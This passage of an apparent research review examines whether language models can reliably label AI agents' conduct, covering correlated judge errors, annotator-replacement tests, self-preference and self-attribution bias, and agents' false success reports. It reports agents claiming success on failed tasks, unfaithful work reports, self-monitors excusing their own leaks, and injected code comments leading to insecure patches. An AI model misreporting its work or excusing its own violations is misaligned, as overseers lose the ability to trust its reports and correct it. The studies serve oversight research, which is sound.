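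The more recent *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even more overlap. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Voting should have worked much better if the errors had been independent, since 15 independent coders who are each right 70% of the time produce a correct majority 95% of the time.

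The paper adds that, on 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, and concludes that the models collectively "know" the answers. That figure is weak evidence, because if 15 models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time.

Random guessing is also a low baseline for shared errors. Test writers design wrong answers to be tempting, so people would probably choose many of the same ones. If the answer key is wrong, models that answer the question correctly are all counted as making the same error. These studies therefore show that models' errors overlap, but not that they overlap more than people's do.

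Choosing a model from another developer helps, but by an uncertain amount. Across the 71 models, Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same developer matched on their errors only about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs. A rise of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy added about 5 points. Across the 349 models, a shared developer added 7 points and a shared architecture another 8, while accuracy added only about 1. Models from different developers can also make the same errors. Google's Text Unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

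Both effects of accuracy lead to more overlap among better models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reached the same conclusion with a measure that adjusts for chance agreement. It also found that model judges give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own. Kim and colleagues describe how this can happen without favoritism. If a judge would give the same wrong answer as the model it is grading, it marks that answer correct. The company could therefore use the most accurate model available to check its agent and still miss the agent's hardest-to-spot errors.

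### Four medical judges

When a label has only two values, such as "rule broken" or "no rule broken", two coders who are both wrong about a task always give it the same label, so the important question is whether they are wrong on the same tasks. Afrasyab's study gives some evidence about this. Four models, each from a different developer, judged whether medical answers allowed for missing information. The gaps came from deleting the second half of the user's last message in 50 health conversations. The table compares the models with the stricter of the two independent clinicians, who approved 26 of the 50 answers that people also rated.

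| Judge | Answers approved | Approved, but clinician rejected | Rejected, but clinician approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 42 | 17 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 40 | 16 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (Google) | 36 | 12 | 2 |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 33 | 9 | 2 |
| Approved by all four | 31 | 8 | 3 |

Most of each judge's errors were lenient, and the judges often made them on the same answers. The clinician rejected 24 answers, and all four judges approved 8 of those. If the judges had made their lenient errors independently, at the rates in the table, all four would have approved only about 2.

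The other clinician approved at least 3 of those 8, and only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient than that clinician. The deletions were also crude and left many questions answerable, so a confident answer to those questions may have been fine. But the judges were also lenient on the 28 answers where Afrasyab judged that important clinical information was missing. On those, the gap between the judges and the human consensus grew from 21 to 29 percentage points.

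Adding judges did little to fix this. When two approvals out of four were enough, the panel approved 16 answers that the stricter clinician did not, about as many as the worst single judges. Requiring all four to approve worked better, with a κ of 0.56, but Grok alone reached 0.55. The sample is too small to choose a rule with confidence. The cautious choice for the company would be to accept "no rule broken" only when every model coder agrees, provided people still check some of the unanimous cases.

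### The alternative annotator test

Models make some of the same mistakes, so agreement among several of them can't show that one is fit to replace a person. The alternative annotator test, or *alt-test*, compares a model with people directly. The model and at least three people label the same 50 to 100 items. For a yes-or-no label, the test works as follows.

1. Leave one person out. For each item, calculate the share of the remaining people whose label the model matches, and the share whose label the left-out person matches.
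2. Calculate ρ(model), the share of items on which the model matches the others at least as well as the left-out person does. Calculate ρ(person) the other way around. Ties count toward both.
3. Choose a margin, ε, to allow for the lower cost of the model. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the people are experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd workers.
4. Use a paired t-test to check whether ρ(model) is significantly greater than ρ(person) − ε. If it is, the model wins against that person.
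5. Repeat this for each person, and correct for running several tests. The recommended method, by Benjamini and Yekutieli, sets stricter thresholds for the p-values and allows for the fact that the comparisons use overlapping labels.
6. Calculate the *winning rate*, which is the share of people the model wins against. It passes at 0.5 or more, so with three people it must win against two.

Suppose three engineers label 100 of the company's tasks. When one engineer is left out, the model and that engineer match the other two engineers' labels equally well on 88 tasks, the model matches them better on 5, and the engineer matches them better on 7. Then ρ(model) is 0.93 and ρ(person) is 0.95. With a margin of 0.15, the model has to exceed 0.95 − 0.15 = 0.80, which it does (p < 0.001).

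A model can therefore pass while being slightly worse than every person in the group, which is reasonable if it is much cheaper. But the margin is a problem when one label is rare. If 6 of the 100 tasks contain a violation and all three engineers find them, a model that always writes "no rule broken" ties with each engineer on 94 tasks and loses on 6. That difference of 0.06 is well within the margin, so this useless model wins against all three engineers. With a margin of 0.1, it would narrowly fail.

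Calderon and colleagues acknowledge this flaw and offer a correction that weights each item by the inverse of its label's frequency. The 6 violations together then count as much as the 94 clean tasks, ρ(model) drops to 0.50, and the model fails the test. But with this weighting, the 100 tasks carry only about as much information as 23 equally weighted ones, so the company would need more tasks with violations to get a precise result.

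The original experiments used six models from 2024 and earlier, and at least one model passed on nine of ten datasets with some form of prompt. Results could differ between categories in the same dataset. On images of skin lesions, all the models that could read images passed on questions about color but struggled with questions about shape. The company should therefore test the model separately on "edited a test" and "failed to ask".

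### Why Parikh's coders passed and then failed

The result of the alt-test also depends on how well the people agree. Parikh ran it on the 50 conversations with a margin of 0.1. Four of the six model coders passed on the people's original labels, each winning against all three people. None of the six passed on the adjudicated labels, though their joint label did by winning against two of the three people.

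The models' labels were the same both times, but adjudication had made the three sets of human labels much more alike, which made them harder for a model to match. A model that reaches the usual reading 85% of the time is a better substitute than a person who does so 75% of the time, but a worse one than a person who does so 95% of the time.

Neither result shows whether the models were good coders. The original labels came from people working separately, as the test requires, but people who agree at only 0.46 are easy to match. The adjudicated labels don't meet that requirement, even though they look like a tougher standard, because one person had shaped all three sets and the left-out person was no longer independent of the other two. It would be better to improve the codebook until new coders agree well without adjudication, and then run the test on their labels.

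### AltRA-Test

The alt-test requires the same people to label every item, which is awkward if the company's engineers take turns reviewing tasks. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It checks whether agreement within a panel of people holds up when a model replaces one of them.

The test draws items at random, with repetition, and picks *k* human labels for each, usually three. It calculates α for this panel, R(human), then replaces one label per item with the model's and calculates α again, R(mixed). The margin depends on how much the people disagree:

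ε = *c* × (*k*₀ / *k*) × (1 − R(human))

Here *c* is the increase in disagreement that the researcher will tolerate, normally 0.1, and *k*₀ is the panel size for which they set *c*, normally three. The second factor shrinks the margin for larger panels, where one replacement matters less. The researcher repeats the draw hundreds of times and calculates R(mixed) − R(human) + ε each time. The model passes if the fifth percentile of these values is above zero.

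With three people, the margin is a tenth of their disagreement (1 − α). The model may lower α by only 0.01 if theirs is 0.90, and by 0.03 if it is 0.70. This test also rejects a model that always writes "no rule broken". When people agree at 0.70 and use "rule broken" for 6% of tasks, putting that model on the panel would reduce α to about 0.33, a much larger drop than the 0.03 allowed.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35%) with a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and in 95 (47%) with the best prompt for each combination. The second figure is somewhat inflated, because trying up to five prompts gives a model several chances to pass. The company should choose its prompt on other tasks before running the test.

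Whether a model passed depended more on the dataset than on the model. Every model passed on the sentiment of restaurant reviews, but none passed on a dataset about loneliness, where α was 0.90 among people and at most 0.61 when a model was included. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best overall, passing with at least one prompt on 16 of the 20 datasets.

One image dataset had known correct answers, so it could be used to check whether the test accepts the right models. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is encouraging, but categories of everyday objects are much easier to define than what counts as an agent asking permission.

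About 100 items were often enough, though tasks with only two labels needed more. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only if human α is at least 0.2, because in their simulations a model that labeled at random began to pass when α was below 0.1. Krippendorff's minimum for tentative conclusions is much higher, at 0.667. At 0.2, a pass means only that the model fits in with people who mostly disagree. The test also can't detect errors that the model shares with the people. If the engineers and the model all overlook edits that the agent reversed, they will all undercount violations and the model will still pass.

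### Testing a model on its own work

Neither test separates a model's own output from the rest. In Parikh's study, five of the six model coders were also among the 60 models under test, so they sometimes labeled their own conversations without being told. But each model had produced only about one in 60 of the conversations, so a coder could have mislabeled all of its own and still passed.

A model that codes other agents' records well may therefore be a poor judge of its own. Suppose the company's agent thinks "leave the test files alone" doesn't cover the helper files that the tests rely on, and edits one. When it labels its own conduct, it will probably read the instruction the same way and write "no rule broken". The same misreading would barely lower its score on other agents' records if those agents rarely touched helper files.

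To test whether the agent can code its own conduct, the company would have to run the test on the agent's own tasks, with reference labels from people who had not seen the agent's self-labels. It could then run the same test on another agent's tasks, matched for difficulty and frequency of violations. If the agent passes only on the other agent's tasks, the company should not rely on the first agent's self-labels.

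## What changes when a model labels its own output

The agent missed 12 of the 20 violations in the company's audit. Some of those misses might have happened with anyone's work, since any coder will overlook some edits in a long record. But two effects arise only when a model labels its own output.

The first bias, which Khullar and colleagues call *self-attribution bias*, depends on where the work appears. The agent may label the same edited test more favorably when it answers a follow-up question than when it judges the test in a fresh context.

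The second effect, *self-preference*, depends on who wrote the work. A model may label its own output more favorably even in a fresh context that names no author. A researcher can measure this by keeping the presentation the same and comparing the model's labels for its own output with its labels for other models' output. This is harder than measuring the first effect because different outputs contain different mistakes.

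### The same patch in a different turn

Khullar and colleagues tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In one experiment, a model wrote a patch (a set of code changes) for a real software bug and rated the patch's correctness from 0 to 10. It gave the rating in the same response as the patch, in a later turn of the same conversation, or in a fresh context. The project's own tests then showed whether the patch worked. A weaker model had failed to fix these bugs, so wrong but plausible patches were likely.

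*AUROC* measures how well the ratings separated working patches from failing ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch has a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counted as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. AUROC was 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.92 in a later turn and 0.89 in the same response. This means the ratings put about 1 pair in 100 in the wrong order in a fresh context, 8 in a later turn and 11 in the same response.

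These figures describe one model, but the paper is inconsistent about which. According to a chart caption, GPT-5 rated its own code and Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's code for comparison, but in the text the monitor is Claude Sonnet 4. The caption fits the design better, because the lower figures come from a model rating its own code and the chart shows only GPT-5's code.

AUROC depends only on the order of the ratings, so adding the same amount to every rating would not change it. It fell because ratings rose more for failing patches than for working ones. The company therefore couldn't undo the bias by requiring a higher score to accept a patch.

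In a second coding experiment, the researchers planted code comments written to look like a maintainer's notes, with instructions to make insecure changes. They kept only the patches that followed these instructions, then asked the models to rate the security risk or decide whether to approve the patch. In one setting, the model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when it appeared as the model's own work.

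In a simulated office where models could forward confidential documents by email, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh context, but 0 when the same leak appeared as its own action. Reversals in the other direction also happened, but 5 to 10 times less often.

Telling the model who wrote the patch had little effect on its ratings. In a fresh context, average ratings usually stayed within half a point of each other whether the prompt named the model itself or another model as the author. An overseer therefore can't test for self-attribution bias by adding "you wrote this" to a prompt. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason before rating didn't consistently reduce the bias.

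The bias is also easy to miss in testing, because developers often evaluate a monitor on a fixed set of examples from other models or people. When Khullar and colleagues tested the self-rating formats on code that a different model had written, AUROC stayed at 0.99. When they presented essays that the models had not written as the models' own, three of the ten models became more lenient and seven became stricter. Some bias appeared in a set of 200 ready-made computer-use scenarios, so such tests don't always hide it. But a company that tested its agent only on other agents' patches could expect an AUROC of 0.99 and get 0.89 in use.

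All these results concern ratings and approval decisions, and nobody has shown how large the effect is for a label with several categories. A change in a rating changes the label only if it crosses the boundary between two categories. If "rule broken" corresponds to a risk of 5 or more, a drop from 6 to 4 changes the label, but a drop from 10 to 8 does not. The company's conduct variable also includes "cannot tell", so leniency could show up as extra "cannot tell" labels instead of false claims of good conduct. The experiments used short, simple prompts and did not cover long tasks with many turns.

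### Fixed criteria with no named author

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested for self-preference in judgments that leave little room for opinion. Twelve models answered the same prompts, and then each model judged all twelve sets of answers, one yes-or-no criterion at a time. Some criteria were instructions such as "no commas", and others were individual tests that a piece of code had to pass. A program determined the correct verdicts. The judging prompt did not say which model had written the answer. These yes-or-no verdicts are closer to the company's conduct label than a rating from 0 to 10 would be.

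For each judge *J* and each model *G*, they calculated an error rate *O*(*J*, *G*), which is the share of the criteria *G* failed that *J* marked as met. They then compared the judge's error rate on its own output with its average error rate on output from unrelated models, leaving out models from its own family:

self-preference ratio = *O*(*J*, *J*) / average of *O*(*J*, *G*) over unrelated models *G*

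A ratio of 1 means the judge is equally lenient toward both. GPT-5's ratio on the code tests was 20. The table shows the error rates behind this and several other ratios.

| Judge | Own failed tests marked as passed | Unrelated models' failed tests marked as passed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 128 of 337 (38%) | 1.9% | 20.15 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 115 of 578 (20%) | 3.3% | 5.97 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 396 of 1,042 (38%) | 22.3% | 1.71 |
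| Llama 4 Maverick | 1,629 of 2,095 (78%) | 57.9% | 1.34 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 926 of 1,772 (52%) | 50.9% | 1.03 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1,172 of 1,962 (60%) | 61.5% | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60 of 953 (6%) | 7.6% | 0.83 |

GPT-5's ratio is so large partly because it made very few errors on other models' code. Claude Haiku 4.5 missed the same share of its own failures, but its ratio was only 1.71 because it also missed many of the other models' failures. Gemma 3 27B showed almost no self-preference but still missed half of all failures. The ratio matters most to someone who uses one model to rank several. If the company wants to know how many of its agent's violations the self-labels catch, the first column is more useful.

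By that measure GPT-5 was far from the worst judge, but its error rate was 38% on its own code, compared with 2% on other models' code. Testing it only on other models' code would not have predicted the higher rate. Its errors on its own code were still a small part of its results, because it failed only 337 of roughly 5,700 tests.

A low ratio does not make a judge good either. Qwen 3 235B caught nearly all failures, including its own, but only 65% of its verdicts were correct. This implies it rejected nearly half of the tests the code had passed.

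Self-preference also varied by task. On the instruction-following criteria, GPT-5's ratio was 1.47, but it was based on 7 errors in 32 failed criteria, with a 95% interval of 0.48 to 2.53. On a medical benchmark with more subjective criteria, GPT-5's ratio was 1.54, while two Llama models judged their own answers more strictly than other models' answers (0.71 and 0.80). The reference for the medical benchmark was a majority vote of five models, so those ratios are less certain.

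Some of the medical criteria described a fault, as "rule broken" does. For these, a judge's odds of wrongly favoring its own answer rose by an extra 8%, a small effect. Output length seems to matter more, at least for code. Across all twelve judges, the ratio on the code tests was 0.90 for the shortest quarter of a judge's own outputs and 5.3 for the longest quarter. Pombal and colleagues suggest that longer outputs are harder to evaluate; if so, an agent's record of 200 actions would be harder still.

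### Why a model misses its own failures

One explanation is familiarity. A language model writes by choosing likely words, so its own output is usually more predictable to it than other text. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) argues that model judges effectively treat likely text as good text. Pombal and colleagues tested this on nine models with public weights by comparing outputs that were about equally predictable to the judge. In the most predictable quarter, the ratio on code was still 1.48, so familiarity doesn't seem to be the whole explanation.

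A model might also recognize its own work. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) reports that self-preference rises linearly with a model's ability to identify its own text. When Pombal and colleagues asked the same nine models whether they had written each output, the ratio on code was 1.88 for their own programs that they recognized and 0.72 for those they didn't. This is consistent with recognition causing self-preference but doesn't prove it, because the recognized programs may have differed in other ways, such as containing mistakes typical of the model.

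The third possibility is that a model misses a bug for the same reason it wrote the bug. GPT-OSS-120B provides some evidence for this. It marked 20% of its own failed tests as passed, but about 30% of the tests that GPT-5, another OpenAI model, had failed. A preference for its own work can't explain greater leniency toward GPT-5. Similar training could have led both models to the same misunderstandings, or GPT-5's mistakes may have been harder to find.

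That last point is the main objection to many claims of self-preference. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had 11 models compare their own answers with other models' answers to math, factual and coding questions with known solutions. Stronger models chose their own answers more often, but their choices were usually correct. When exactly one of two math solutions was right and Qwen2.5-72B chose its own, that solution was correct about 97% of the time.

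Qwen2.5-72B did much worse when its own solution was wrong and the other was right, choosing its own in 86% of those cases. A model that has solved a problem incorrectly may well accept the same kind of wrong answer from anyone, so these choices may not show bias toward its own work.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge was just as likely to vote for the replacement, self-preference could not explain its vote. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference exceeded the baseline set by the replacement answers, and about half of the re-examined results remained statistically significant.

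On the math questions, apparent self-preference fell by 99% on average, but some individual judges still showed large effects. Judges that were more likely to vote for other models' wrong answers than for their own offset the judges that favored themselves. Qwen2.5-72B was still 20 percentage points more likely to vote for its own wrong answer than for another model's, though this figure comes from only 20 questions. On factual questions, the gap was 19 points for Qwen2.5-72B and 23 for Llama 3.3 70B. By contrast, GPT-4 was 18 points less likely to vote for its own inferior news summaries than for another model's.

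These results show that a raw self-preference score means little without a control for difficulty, but the 10.4% figure does not apply to the company's labels. It comes from older models choosing between two answers, and Pombal and colleagues found much stronger self-preference in such comparisons than in separate yes-or-no judgments.

Pombal and colleagues also controlled for test difficulty by looking only at tests that both GPT-5 and one other model had failed. GPT-5 was still about 5 times as likely to mark its own failing code as passing as it was Claude Sonnet 4.5's, and 12 times as likely as it was Qwen 3 235B's. The intervals are wide (3 to 13 and 6 to 39), but both lie well above 1. Two programs can fail the same test because of different bugs, though, so this doesn't control for how visible each bug is.

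The company's count of violations is wrong under either explanation, but the remedy depends on which one is right. Disguising the agent's style might help if recognition is the cause, but it wouldn't help if the agent misunderstands the rule.

### Labels from a codebook

Only a few studies have used labels like the company's, where a coder chooses among several categories. One is Parikh's study, in which model coders sometimes labeled their own conversations. The six coders included two models each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. If they described their own developer's models differently from the rest, that alone could have produced the differences the study found between developers.

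Parikh checked this by repeating the analysis three times, leaving out one developer's coders each time. The analysis used η² (eta squared), the share of the variation between models that is associated with their developer. For naming the user's feelings, which Anthropic's models did most, η² was 0.59 with all six coders and 0.57 without Anthropic's. For citing their own rules or nature, which Google's models did most, it was 0.52 with all six and 0.47 without Google's. All six differences between developers remained significant in every version, although η² for one of them fell from 0.58 to 0.43 without Google's coders. Results from a simple program that searched for self-references also correlated with the coded rates at 0.75.

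The differences between developers therefore did not come from coders favoring their own developer's models. But this doesn't show that each coder labeled its own conversations correctly. Parikh also looked for coding errors specific to one developer and found none, but with only 50 human-labeled conversations could rule out only a large bias.

Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, used GPT-OSS-120B to label the topics of 256,000 texts from 16 models, including its own. On a sample of 32,768 texts, its labels matched those of Claude Opus 4.5 on 75% and those of Gemini 2.5 Flash on 72%. The two outside models matched each other on 72%. All three models labeled more than half of the GPT-OSS models' texts as mathematics or programming. These results are reassuring for neutral categories, where a label such as "physics" is no more flattering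 than "music", but they may not extend to labels that reflect well or badly on a model. The agreement figures also don't separate GPT-OSS-120B's own texts from the rest.

### A crossed design

The company can measure the own-output effect directly if it has two agents. It can collect violations by agents A and B that people or a program have confirmed, then have each agent label all of them in fresh contexts with the agents' names removed.

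| Labeler | Share of A's violations missed | Share of B's violations missed |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 20% |
| B | 24% | 22% |

Agent A misses 10 percentage points more of its own violations than of B's. But B also misses more of A's violations than of its own, so A's are probably harder to spot. The two gaps can be written as follows:

A's gap: 30 − 20 = extra difficulty of A's violations + A's own-output effect

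B's gap: 24 − 22 = extra difficulty of A's violations − B's own-output effect

Subtracting the second line from the first removes the difficulty and leaves 8 points, which is the sum of the two own-output effects. If the effect is equally large in both agents, it is

(30 − 20 − 24 + 22) / 2 = 4 points

So 4 of A's 10 points come from labeling its own work, and the other 6 come from the difficulty of its violations. Differences in the agents' general strictness also cancel out, because each gap compares an agent with itself.

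The assumption of equal effects is a weak point because the four numbers determine only the sum of the effects. A's effect could be 8 points and B's zero. A third labeler, from an unrelated family, can separate the two. If it misses 27% of A's violations and 21% of B's, the extra difficulty of A's violations is 6 points, and the effect is 4 points for each agent. If it misses the same share of both, A's effect is 10 points and B's is −2, so B is slightly stricter when labeling its own output.

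This calculation also assumes that A's violations are equally hard for every labeler to detect, apart from the own-output effect. But A may repeat its misreading of a rule when labeling, as in the helper files example. The design counts such misses as part of the own-output effect, so it can't distinguish leniency from a repeated misunderstanding.

If A is lenient toward itself, it should miss more of its own violations but raise fewer false alarms on its own clean tasks. If it makes more of both errors on its own work, it is judging that work less accurately, and leniency alone doesn't explain the errors. To check this, the company should have both agents label a set of clean tasks from each agent and make the same calculation for false alarms.

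Self-attribution bias is easier to measure because the same violations can be shown to the model in both contexts. If A misses 30% of its violations in a fresh context and 36% when they appear in its own earlier turns, their position accounts for the 6-point difference.

Measuring a small effect takes many violations, however. With 100 from each agent, the estimate of 4 points would have a margin of error of about 8 points, if the four rates are treated as independent. Reducing the margin to 4 points would take about 435 violations from each agent. If 6% of tasks contain a violation, that means checking about 7,250 tasks per agent. The company's audit found only 20 violations, so the company would have to add tasks designed to elicit more.

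### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to ask for the label in a fresh context. Khullar and colleagues say that this makes the failures they found relatively easy to avoid. It takes more computation than a follow-up question, because the system has to process the record again and can't reuse its work from the original conversation. The model also loses access to the internal processing behind its answer, and Barak and colleagues hoped this access would make confessions more informative. The company should hold back the agent's closing message at first, as with human coders.

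A fresh context removes only self-attribution bias. GPT-5 marked 38% of its own failed tests as passed even though each judgment was a separate request. To reduce self-preference, the company needs a different model as the judge. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* suggests reserving one family of models for evaluation and keeping it out of every system under test, but warns that some bias may remain because models from different families learn from overlapping data. GPT-OSS-120B judged GPT-5 leniently, which is a reason to avoid using a judge from the same developer as the agent.

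Several models can also vote on a label. When Pombal and colleagues replaced GPT-5's verdicts on the code tests with a majority vote of five models from different families, the ratio for GPT-5's output fell from 20 to 4.2. GPT-5 was only one of the five judges, so much of what remains probably comes from bugs that were hard for all five to detect.

The evidence on asking the model to reason before it labels is mixed. Chen and colleagues found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned first, and least often when they reasoned at length. But when Roytburg and colleagues repeated the test with their baseline, the benefit was inconsistent, and self-preference increased in Qwen models. Pombal and colleagues found that setting a reasoning effort for Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the share of instruction-following criteria it judged correctly from 84% at its default setting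 to 92%, but its self-preference ratio also rose, from 0.98 to about 1.6. The ratio can rise if reasoning removes more of the errors on other models' output than on the judge's own. The extra accuracy is still worthwhile, but it doesn't make the model an independent coder of its own work.

For rules that a program can check, the company can avoid both effects by comparing the files. For the rest, it could have the agent and an unrelated model label each record in fresh contexts, then have a person review the tasks where the two labels differ and some where they agree.

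## How agents' reports about their own work compare with the record

At the end of each task, the company's agent also reports whether it finished. The company can check that report against the files, databases and test results the task left behind. When an agent reports that it completed a task but the record shows that it did not, the report is a *false success*.

Studies express the frequency of false success in several ways, and the figures can differ widely. Suppose the company's agent fails 1,000 of its 10,000 tasks. It labels 400 of those failures "completed" and labels every other task correctly. Its labels are right on 96% of tasks, but it has reported 40% of its failures as successes, and about 4% of its "completed" labels (400 of 9,400) are false. Someone who relies on the agent to report failures needs the 40% figure, because the 96% mostly reflects how rarely the agent fails.

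### Failures that agents report as successes

Advani examined 1,879 failed AppWorld runs in which the agent had entered a status. The agent had entered "success" in 1,425 of them (75.8%) and "fail" in the rest. The runs come from the two agent designs that sometimes enter "fail", and from models that are now old (GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder). The rate of "success" entries was highest on Spotify tasks (94.5%) and lowest on Amazon tasks (65.2%). Advani suggests that failure is harder to hide in shopping tasks because they require a concrete change, such as an order, while music tasks mostly involve reading.

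Advani also studied 9,876 customer-service conversations by eight newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The conversations come from tau2-bench, a set of simulated tasks such as changing a flight or issuing a refund, where a program checks whether the agent made the right changes. The agents failed 1,730 times. They had no status field to fill in, so Advani searched their closing messages for phrases claiming completion, such as "has been processed", and phrases admitting failure or handing the customer over to a person.

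By this method, false success made up 45% of 393 failures in the airline domain, 47% of 895 in retail and 3% of 442 in telecom. Another 17% to 24% of closing messages, depending on the domain, matched both sets of phrases or neither. If all of those were false successes, the rates would be 62%, 71% and 21%, so telecom would still be far lower. In telecom the simulated customer can check the result independently, which may discourage false claims or expose them before the conversation ends. But telecom is the only domain where the customer can do this, and Advani does not claim that the customer's checks caused the difference.

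Rates also varied by model, from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which reasons at length before it acts. In its reasoning, it tended to write out why an action should have worked instead of checking that it had.

In the same conversations, a customer who is told that a refund has gone through can usually believe it. If all 8,146 successful runs ended with a claim of success, 616 of 8,762 such claims were false, or about 7%. But a manager who waits for the agent to report failed refunds will miss many of them.

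In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) tested two agents on the same 361 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate ordinary desktop programs. The stronger agent, built on Qwen 3.7 Plus, fully solved 290 tasks. Of its 71 failures, 64 (90%) ended with a claim of success, six ran out of steps and one stopped at a content filter. The agent had a command for declaring failure but never used it in about 9,100 model calls. Its claims of success were right 81% of the time (267 of 331), but only 41% of the time when made after more than 50 steps.

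That agent did not report failure partly because another component checks whether each task is possible before the agent starts. This component refused 20 of the 27 impossible tasks, which removed many of the cases in which an agent would most naturally declare failure. The other seven reached the agent, and it claimed success on all of them.

The weaker agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, failed 248 tasks and claimed success on 118 of them (48%). Kumar and colleagues count 142 declared failures for this agent and none for the stronger one, and they conclude that greater capability removed the willingness to report trouble. However, many of the declared failures may be forced stops rather than admissions by the agent. In their data, the weaker agent claimed success in 214 runs and hit the 100-step limit in 147, which add up to the total of 361 runs. If no run did both, all 142 declared failures came from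 runs that hit the limit.

The lowest error rate comes from mathematics. *AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models 341 tasks each in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Each agent was supposed to finish by reporting "solved" or "unsolved". Of 2,969 final reports, 2,959 (99.7%) matched the checker's verdict, and the other 10 were false claims of success.

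The agents failed in 1,369 of 3,069 runs, so the 99.7% accuracy does not merely reflect a lack of failures. Because 100 runs had no final report, between 1,269 and 1,369 of the failed runs had one. The agents falsely claimed success in less than 1% of failures, whichever of these totals is used. GPT-6 Astra, which solved the most tasks, made two false claims in 60 failures, too few to compare it with the other models.

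The agents also had a reason to falsely claim success. If an agent reported "unsolved" before spending 10% of its $200 budget, the software normally prompted it to keep working. This happened in 835 runs. In any of them, the agent could have stopped immediately by reporting "solved".

### Why the rates differ so much

The table puts these results on the same denominator.

| Agents and tasks | Failed runs | Share reported as success |
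|---|---|---|
| Four older models, personal apps | 1,879 with a status | 76% |
| Eight models, airline customer service | 393 | 45% |
| Eight models, retail customer service | 895 | 47% |
| Eight models, telecom customer service | 442 | 3% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus, desktop programs | 71 | 90% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, desktop programs | 248 | 48% |
| Nine models, Lean proofs | About 1,300 with a report | Under 1% |

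How easily an agent can check its own work before reporting is a more likely explanation for the pattern than the model's age, because Qwen 3.7 Plus is a 2026 model and has the highest rate. An agent writing a Lean proof can compile it, which is a check nearly equivalent to the final grading, while an agent in AppWorld cannot run the tests that will grade it. A desktop agent has to look at the screen and decide whether a document now matches the request, which is sometimes a matter of degree. Qwen 3.7 Plus earned partial credit on thirteen tasks, so some of its false claims described work that was partly right.

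How developers ask for the label probably matters too. The Lean agents' instructions listed "solved" and "unsolved" as two ordinary ways to end a run and included a request to describe any remaining obstacle. A customer-service agent instead writes its last message to a customer who wants good news, and Advani had to infer a label from the wording. These studies don't show how much the way of asking matters, because none of them varied it while keeping the task the same.

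The company should also count how often its agent uses the label "not completed". The Lean agents reported "unsolved" well over a thousand times. Qwen 3.7 Plus never declared failure, so its label was nearly as uninformative as those of the AppWorld designs that always enter "success". If the company's agent has 10,000 tasks and no "not completed" labels, the company should suspect a fault in the reporting procedure before concluding that the agent completed every task.

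For coding tasks, the company can copy one feature of the Lean setup by having the agent run the project's full tests right before it labels the outcome, so that it has current evidence to report. The agent could still ignore a failed test, but the log would show that it had seen the failure.

### Reports that are partly true

Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked coding agents' work reports claim by claim in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, because a single label for a whole task could hide one false claim among nine true ones. They compared 435 reports from SWE-chat, a public collection of real sessions between developers and coding agents, with the conversation and tool records that came before them. In 162 reports (37%), at least one claim was *unfaithful*, meaning that the records contradicted it or did not fully support it. Of these reports,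 57 had three or more unfaithful claims.

The share of individual claims that were unfaithful was lower. Yang and colleagues also tested an automatic detector on 2,356 claims from 409 of the reports. The detector's published precision and recall imply that about 480 of those claims, or one in five, were unfaithful.

The 37% measures unfaithful reporting, not task failure or lying. An agent can do a job correctly and then miscount the files it edited. A claim that goes beyond the evidence also counts as unfaithful, even if it is true. One author made these annotations and another verified them, so there is no measure of agreement between independent annotators.

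Yang and colleagues used a different set of 339 claims to find out what kinds of unfaithful claims agents make. In each case, a user had challenged the claim and the agent had then admitted or corrected the problem. Two authors independently coded the claims into eleven subtypes (average κ = 0.76) and grouped the subtypes into four categories. Some claims belong to more than one category.

| Category | Claims (of 339) | Example |
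|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 235 (69%) | The agent reported "Done" after sending its changes to the wrong branch of the project |
| Misreported observations | 45 (13%) | The agent reported 14 pending to-do items when there were ten |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12%) | The agent blamed one audio component for a silence without isolating the cause |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8%) | The agent reported a new version as healthy on the strength of a check of the old one |

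These shares don't describe the 162 reports in the random sample. A developer is more likely to notice a feature that still doesn't work than a wrong explanation of why it broke, so overstated success is probably more common among challenged claims than among all unfaithful ones.

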